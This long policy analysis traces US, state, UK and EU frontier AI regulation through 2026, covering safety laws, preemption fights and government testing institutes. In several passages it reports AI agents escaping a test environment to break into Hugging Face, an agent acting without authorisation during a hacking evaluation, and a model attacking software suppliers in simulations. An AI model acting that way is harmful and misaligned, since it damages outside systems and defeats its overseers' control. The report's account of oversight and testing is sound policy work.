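On 31 December 2025, no American law imposed a duty specific to catastrophic risk on frontier developers, although a federal order had done so a year earlier. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026.

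### Chip controls and the 2023 order

The Commerce Department issued chip controls on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. They required companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The government wanted to slow China's military use of AI and was not responding to an AI incident or public demonstration. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, soon designed a slower version that fell just under the limits, and the department tightened the limits to cover it in October 2023.

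The controls matter for readiness because they affect how many countries can build frontier models, and so how many governments would have to agree on any limits. They don't require American companies to make their models safer.

The Trump administration loosened chip export controls. In May 2025 it cancelled a Biden rule that would have extended export licensing to most of the world, two days before companies had to comply. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

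Policy began to tighten again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, also led members of both parties to seek chip limits in the annual defence bill. The 2022 controls work through licences, so officials can loosen them one customer at a time without repealing anything. The table therefore makes chip policy look steadier than it was.

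President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement took effect in early 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports but never finalized it.

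President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty after about a year. The federal testing centre set up after the order continued under a new name, but it had no power to demand a company's test results.

### How a vetoed bill led to three state laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

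The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts to recommend something better. In their June 2025 report, the experts favoured making companies disclose what they do about risk, protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports and using outside evaluators.

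Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which he expanded after the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, describes its main features as public disclosure of safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 uses the measure of model size that Newsom had criticised, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger change from the vetoed bill is that SB 53 does not try to forbid dangerous releases.

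New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it to follow California's law more closely, which they did in early 2026.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
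|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed July 2026 |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
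| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Main duties begin | – | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits a year later |

Illinois's SB 315 brought back the audit requirement that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the requirement has no equivalent in California or New York law. The rest of SB 315 largely follows those two states' earlier laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If Newsom had signed California's SB 1047, compulsory audits would have begun in January 2026, so his veto delayed them by two years.

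In September 2026 California returned to auditing with two more laws. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up a voluntary system in which approved organisations assess AI models. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, says it puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's experts. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, so California's registry could help Illinois companies find qualified ones.

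The three states' laws may affect developers well outside those states. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

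The three states' laws still set a modest standard. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety plan, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model whose training used $1 billion of computing could have brought a fine of up to $100 million. None of the three states can order a company to withdraw a model just because it is dangerous, and none has a team able to test models.

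### The federal campaign against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

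An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and officials carried this one out slowly. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department had until March to identify the state laws it considered onerous, but its review was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override state AI laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

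Political pressure may have achieved more than legal action. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill.

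Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original Act. The earlier postponement suggests the Act was in trouble anyway, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason it was replaced.

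Illinois enacted its AI safety law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). By early December 2026, the federal campaign had not overturned any of the three frontier AI laws.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can clearly displace state law on this subject, and the first serious bipartisan proposal included preemption. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its safety provisions closely follow the state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years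 from regulating how companies develop AI models.

Critics attacked both parts of the deal. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because it would preempt state laws. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption.

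The sponsors split up the draft, and on 23 July they introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The Act's duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

- Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
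- A company that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish and follow a safety plan. An auditor would check each year that it had done so.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The last of these duties fills a gap in the state laws and the Seoul promises, which let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. But under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects its model to add $100 billion to the economy could argue that the model easily meets this standard despite a 1% chance of a $5 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $50 million. Some of the people who would bear the loss might get none of the benefits.

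The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", including its use inside the company. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the danger is too urgent for a warning, the secretary could issue a provisional order without one, lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

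This power would give the United States the authority to act on the same day, a test it failed in 2026. But it would depend on a single political appointee, the secretary. The bill forbids every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds by any other means. If the secretary refused to act, other officials would have to persuade the secretary or wait for Congress.

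### What preemption would remove

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. The clause is narrower than the June draft's version but has no end date.

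The bill could also override state rules before the federal ones are ready. It gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans and set up auditor licensing, but its preemption clause includes no matching delay. State attorneys general could keep part of their role by opting in to receive company reports and enforce some of the federal duties.

Technology companies argue that a single national rule would be cheaper to follow. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and by the group's count states enacted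 131 of those in 2025. The argument for a single rule is weaker for the three frontier laws, because they are already so similar.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed this debate. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most incidents. If a federal law kept that limit, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in force under floor preemption but not under the original clause.

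Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revised bill would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Neither chamber had voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach the House floor in December. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

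Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported the revised bill, it would need four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Leaving stricter state laws in force makes the bill more attractive to Democrats and safety groups, but it removes what many Republicans and technology companies most wanted.

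### Company pledges weakened too

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House they would test models before release and share information about risks. They said the promises would last until regulation covered the same subjects. That September Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Both changes fit the erosion hypothesis, and both companies pointed to competition.

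SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but the law allows such changes. It requires a large developer to follow its published safety plan, but the developer can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when a company drops a promise, but California cannot make the company keep it. The White House Accord of September 2026 added new promises, which are also voluntary.

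### Did the rules accumulate?

States kept adding AI laws from 2024 to 2026, while the federal government imposed duties on developers and then removed them. The state laws are the best American evidence of AI policy maturing steadily. California passed SB 53 about three months after the experts reported, without an incident forcing it to act, and New York followed within three months. Illinois added an audit requirement the next year, but its legislature passed SB 315 soon after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, so the announcement may have helped the bill pass.

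The United States mostly added disclosure requirements. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's bill included a ban on dangerous releases, but no state law since has included one. On the four tests of readiness, the states have some rules in force, but they have gained little technical capacity or authority to stop a model and have no working arrangements with other countries.

Federal policy changed more with elections than with the passage of time. A change of president ended the reporting duty and, a few months later, the 2024 policy on gain-of-function research. The midterms then improved the state laws' chances of survival, even before the new Congress met. A statute would be harder to reverse than an order, since repealing it would normally take both chambers and the president.

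Some of the drafting outlasted the reversals. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Biden's order introduced, reappeared in SB 1047, all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill also draws on the state laws for its safety plans and incident reports. If Congress acts in 2027, it will have a workable text and a year of experience with SB 53, neither of which existed in 2023. But if it passes the bill with the original preemption clause, federal law will replace the product of three years of state lawmaking, and its effect will depend on how willing a single federal department is to enforce it.

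## How long does it take a government to build technical capacity?

A safety law such as the FRONTIER Act works only if the department enforcing it can judge for itself whether a model is dangerous. Britain, the United States and the EU have each tried to build a team that can do this. The British and American teams were testing unreleased models within a year of being founded. Britain took about three years to assemble more than 100 technical staff. The American team lost several leaders and stopped publishing its results just as models were becoming more dangerous.

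### What it takes to test a frontier model

Suppose a company gives government testers three weeks with a model before release. The testers and the company first agree on terms, such as whether the testers can use a version without its safety filters. The testers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, because a model without tools looks weaker than it is. To measure its hacking ability, they let it attack a simulated network many times and compare its results with those of human experts. They also read the records of what it did, because the final score may not reflect a dangerous action.

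**Specialists and pay.** Few people have built or tested frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies. A British job advert from August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered between £65,000 and £145,000. To offer that much, the institute had to go outside the civil service's pay framework for digital staff. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, so the institute also has to attract people who want to influence policy. The EU has less freedom over pay, and its rigid salary scales have slowed hiring, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

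The British job requires a security clearance that normally depends on five years' residence in the UK, which excludes many foreign researchers at any salary.

**Computing power.** The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. It needs a lot because a model that fails a hacking task on a small computing budget may succeed if testers let it work for longer. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports the institute's July 2026 warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government can rent computing power within weeks, but building its own takes years. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in July 2025, nearly two years after the government announced it. Ministers announced a larger machine in Edinburgh in 2023, but a new government shelved it in 2024 and then revived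 it in 2025.

**Access.** Britain has agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its science department, DSIT (2026). This kind of access depends on a company's trust or a legal power to demand it, and money does little to secure it. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *AI*, described the British institute as the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with its Mythos model. If that is right, a government with an equally skilled team but a worse relationship with Anthropic could not have tested Mythos.

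**Validated methods.** A test is valid if its result predicts what the model will do in real use. Validity is hard to establish for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they examine every step. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

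Methods also go out of date. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Once models pass most of the tasks in a test, testers need harder ones. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, if a team spent two years on a test, models could perform eight times as well in those areas by the time it was finished. The international network of institutes lets members share methods, which saves some of this work.

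Testers also need somewhere safe to run the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test, and a government test could go wrong in the same way. The AI Security Institute has reported that an agent did something unauthorised during a routine hacking evaluation. On 1 October 2026, almost three years after it began evaluating models, the institute described how it had recently made its tests more secure and what work remained.

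| Requirement | What money can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Recruitment, if pay rules allow it | Training people who have never worked on frontier models |
| Security clearance | Processing of applications | Meeting the residence condition |
| Computing power | Renting capacity | Building a national supercomputer |
| Access to models | Very little | Earning companies' trust or passing a law |
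| Validated methods | More test runs and more human experts for comparison | Learning whether test results match what happens after release |
| A secure place to test | Equipment and engineers | Finding weaknesses that only appear in use |

### Britain, the United States and the EU compared

The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute also dates from November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024. The table gives figures for early December 2026, or the latest available before then.

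| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | AP calls the centre "tiny" | 38 in the AI safety team, out of 145 staff |
| First pre-release test made public | June 2024, 7 months after founding | October 2024, 11 months after founding | None in the first 34 months |
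| Testing so far | More than 30 models | 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026 | No evaluation made public |
| Power to demand access | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | Yes, after several steps |

The British figures are official. The American budget figure comes from AP, and the EU staff numbers come from a Commission official who spoke to Soares. Some members of the EU's safety team may not test models. The dates of the first British and American tests come from Anthropic's announcements, so either institute could have tested another model earlier without anyone announcing it.

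The seven-month figure understates how long Britain took, because the taskforce had already spent half a year hiring. The first public test came 14 months after the taskforce was announced. The technical staff grew from about 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 by early 2026, more than tripling in under two years, which is very fast for a public body. At one doubling every eight months, model performance in the fastest-moving areas would have risen almost sevenfold over the same period. Headcount is a crude measure of what a team can do, especially since testers can use AI tools, but the comparison suggests that even the best-funded institute has had trouble keeping up.

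The number of tests is a poor guide to capacity. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the American centre had, at least nominally, carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models. Its budget was about an eighth of the British one. But an evaluation can be anything from a quick check of one skill to weeks of expert work, and DSIT counted models, not evaluations.

Britain has continued to increase its spending. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the institute would get another £120 million. If the government spreads that over three years, the institute's yearly budget will rise by about 60%. The same government budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The new unit could fill a gap,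 since the institute studies models before release and may not be equipped to contain one that is already causing damage.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, spent its first 18 months preparing the code of practice and other guidance for companies, and it had only a small team when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Dagens PS says enforcement will probably need more than 150.

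The EU's AI Office may wait a while for more staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. In the meantime, the office can interview company staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The AI Act also lets it appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. These options reduce the need for permanent staff, but the office still needs someone who can understand the experts' findings.

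### How the American centre lost ground

The American institute hired well at the start but had more trouble finding money. In April 2024 it made Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's team for making language models behave as intended, its head of AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Its parent agency, NIST, was short of cash and had asked Congress for $65 million to carry out President Biden's AI order, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). Two years later, a draft bill in Congress proposed $300 million for the centre over three years, ten times its existing budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

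In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. It became the AI industry's main point of contact in government. It also took on the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries (Oduro 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). But it kept its core testing work, including evaluating AI capabilities that could threaten national security (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). The new name and mission therefore did less damage to its technical capacity than the disputes of 2026.

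Those disputes began in April, when the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the details from its website. Görgen describes a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should evaluate models. A draft executive order would have had the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying, test the models in secret. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May and signed a weaker order in early June.

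National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The article also reported that the White House had ordered the centre to take down the May announcement, that the centre was still testing models internally, and that OpenAI was among the companies that wanted to preserve the centre's role.

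In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, and in November AP found that it still was not publishing its research. The director who took over in the spring had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. The administration had meanwhile renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

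In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an AP story that PBS News carried on 8 November (*AP sources*, 2026). The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

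Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. AP gave no example of an altered finding. There are also good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals copy it. But when the centre published its assessments, other researchers could check its methods, and Congress could compare its findings with what officials did about them. Without published assessments, outsiders would struggle to tell whether political pressure had changed a result.

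The loss of leaders may do more lasting damage than the new reporting line. Testing agreements depend on trust between particular people, and companies that deal with a different director every few months have less reason to share sensitive models. The American record from 2024 to 2026 fits the erosion hypothesis, but not completely, because the centre ran many of its tests after the change of government.

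### How long older agencies took

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became a large technical regulator very quickly. It opened in January 1975, after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the late 1970s the NRC had well over 2,000 staff, roughly 20 times the number of technical staff at Britain's institute.

The NRC could start at that scale because it inherited regulatory staff, rules and files from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been licensing civilian reactors since the 1950s. It therefore began with about two decades of experience, but it also inherited some bad habits. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

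A future AI regulator could inherit staff and methods from today's institutes in the same way. This is a strong reason to build the institutes before legislators are willing to give them any powers. If Congress or Parliament responds to an incident by creating a regulator within months, the regulator will need experienced testers, and nobody can train 100 of them in that time. Its job would be harder than the NRC's was, because a frontier model may be outdated within a year, while a reactor runs for decades on much the same design.

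The Office of Technology Assessment shows how easily a government can lose this kind of expertise. Congress created the office in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology, and it produced around 750 studies. By the 1990s it was similar in size to the EU AI Office, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of a little over $20 million a year, though it never tested products. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut the legislature's spending. The office, which had taken more than two decades to develop, closed in September 1995.

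Congress was slow to rebuild its technical capacity after it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team only in 2019, 24 years after the closure.

As with gain-of-function policy, extra years also bring more elections. If a government had, for illustration, a 5% chance each year of closing or severely weakening its testing body, the body would have about a 46% chance of surviving 15 years intact. A body with its own statute and steady funding should do better. The NRC has both, and fees from nuclear companies now cover most of its budget.

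### From testing a model to stopping its release

By early 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but it had no power to block the release of any of them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September the institute published the results of simulations in which Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The institute says it supports developers' safety decisions, and testers can persuade a company to fix a problem before release, but a company that disagrees with them can release the model anyway.

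American testers are in the same position. The executive order that Trump declined to sign in May would have asked companies for early access to their models, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The number of private evaluators is growing, but AP points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them altogether.

The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, but it would normally question the developer and evaluate the model first. Its small team would need to produce evidence strong enough to survive a challenge from one of the world's richest companies. These steps protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but together they could take weeks or months, and a dangerous model might spread within days.

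In March 1979, two weeks before Three Mile Island, the NRC learned that engineers had used faulty calculations to judge whether pipes at five reactors could withstand an earthquake. Before anyone was hurt, it ordered all five to close until their owners had checked the pipes. The order was expensive and controversial, but the commission had staff who understood the error and the legal authority to act on it. To do the same with a frontier model, a government would need something like the British institute's testers and the AI Office's powers. In early December 2026, Britain, the United States and the EU each lacked at least one of these.

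## Do capability shocks or elapsed years drive AI policy?

Between November 2022 and July 2026, four events took officials by surprise. Three were capability shocks: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model called R1, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. In the fourth, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems.

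Each event changed the debate within weeks or months, but most of the quick responses were voluntary. Most binding rules came from work that had started earlier.

| Event | Policy in the months before | Policy in the months after | Best-fitting hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU bill under negotiation; American chip limits (October); Chinese rules on AI-generated media (November) | Chinese draft rules (April 2023); American company pledges (July); American reporting duty (October) | Prepared response in the EU and China; crisis response followed by erosion in the United States |
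| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Veto of California's SB 1047 (September 2024); tighter American chip limits (December) | American order to remove barriers to AI (January); weaker safety text at the Paris summit (February) | Erosion, though the American election explains much of it |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | White House campaign against state AI laws | Testing agreements (May); voluntary testing order (June); Illinois's law (July) | Prepared response, with a small gain in readiness |
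| Hugging Face breach, disclosed 16 July 2026 | The June order; Illinois's law (6 July) | Bills in Congress (July); EU questions to developers (August); White House Accord (September) | Prepared response in the EU; crisis response in the United States, with little gain in readiness so far |

### ChatGPT

Governments were already working on AI when ChatGPT appeared, and some of what followed would have happened anyway. For example, NIST published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks eight weeks after the release, but Congress had ordered it two years earlier.

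China published draft rules on chatbots and Britain announced an AI taskforce in April 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT, and thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter.

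The White House had less to build on than Brussels or Beijing. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, he ordered developers to report to the government. This partly fits the crisis-response hypothesis, but under that hypothesis readiness should stay at its new level until the next shock, and the reporting duty lasted only until the next president took office.

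### DeepSeek and the case for speed

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and anyone could download it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. President Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Policy then shifted towards speeding up AI development. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That same week, the European Commission said it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

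DeepSeek was not the main cause of these changes. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office, as he had promised during his campaign, and DeepSeek released R1 that same day. Four days before Nvidia's shares fell, he also ordered officials to remove barriers to AI and write the new plan. R1 gave supporters of this approach a better argument, but the election had already put them in charge.

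Within two weeks, Italy had blocked DeepSeek's app and Texas had banned it from state-owned devices. Both governments were worried about personal data and Chinese access to it, so these measures did little to prepare them for a catastrophe.

Crisis response and prepared response both assume that a shock makes governments want more control over a technology. But a shock from a rival country can make them want to develop it faster. American opponents of regulation made the same argument about China when Mythos led to calls for government testing in 2026.

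### How Mythos led to a voluntary testing order

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and set up a $100 million coalition to strengthen computer defences, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026). On 30 April the Trump administration blocked an expansion of the coalition.

Talk of government vetting began on 4 May, when news reports said the administration was considering whether to require clearance for new models. The next day, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier focus on rapid innovation. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, compared the clearance plan to the FDA's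 vetting of drugs.

The draft executive order was much weaker than that comparison suggests. It asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, but they could refuse. According to Görgen, its one mandatory provision directed the attorney general to enforce an existing computer-crime law against people who use AI to break into computers.

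The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and former White House AI adviser David Sacks each spoke to Trump that morning or the evening before. Sacks had told officials he worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. Trump called off the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 May Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold".

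Four days later Trump signed an order that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called this a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety, in comments quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Ball still thought the order was a mistake, because it prepared the way for a licensing system and he couldn't see how 30 days of access would make models safer.

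It is unclear why Trump changed his mind in twelve days. Mythos had clearly put testing on the agenda, but a few phone calls temporarily stopped the order. If Trump had not reversed himself, Mythos would look like a shock that changed almost nothing at the federal level.

### The June takedown

Later in June the administration went well beyond voluntary testing when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls around the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls the month's events an "unprecedented expansion" of federal oversight of frontier AI. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, said the testing scheme was clearly "not voluntary at all", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight.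 That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

At the administration's request, OpenAI then gave only a small group of approved partners access to its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks while government testers examined them. A White House official said OpenAI did not need permission to release the models.

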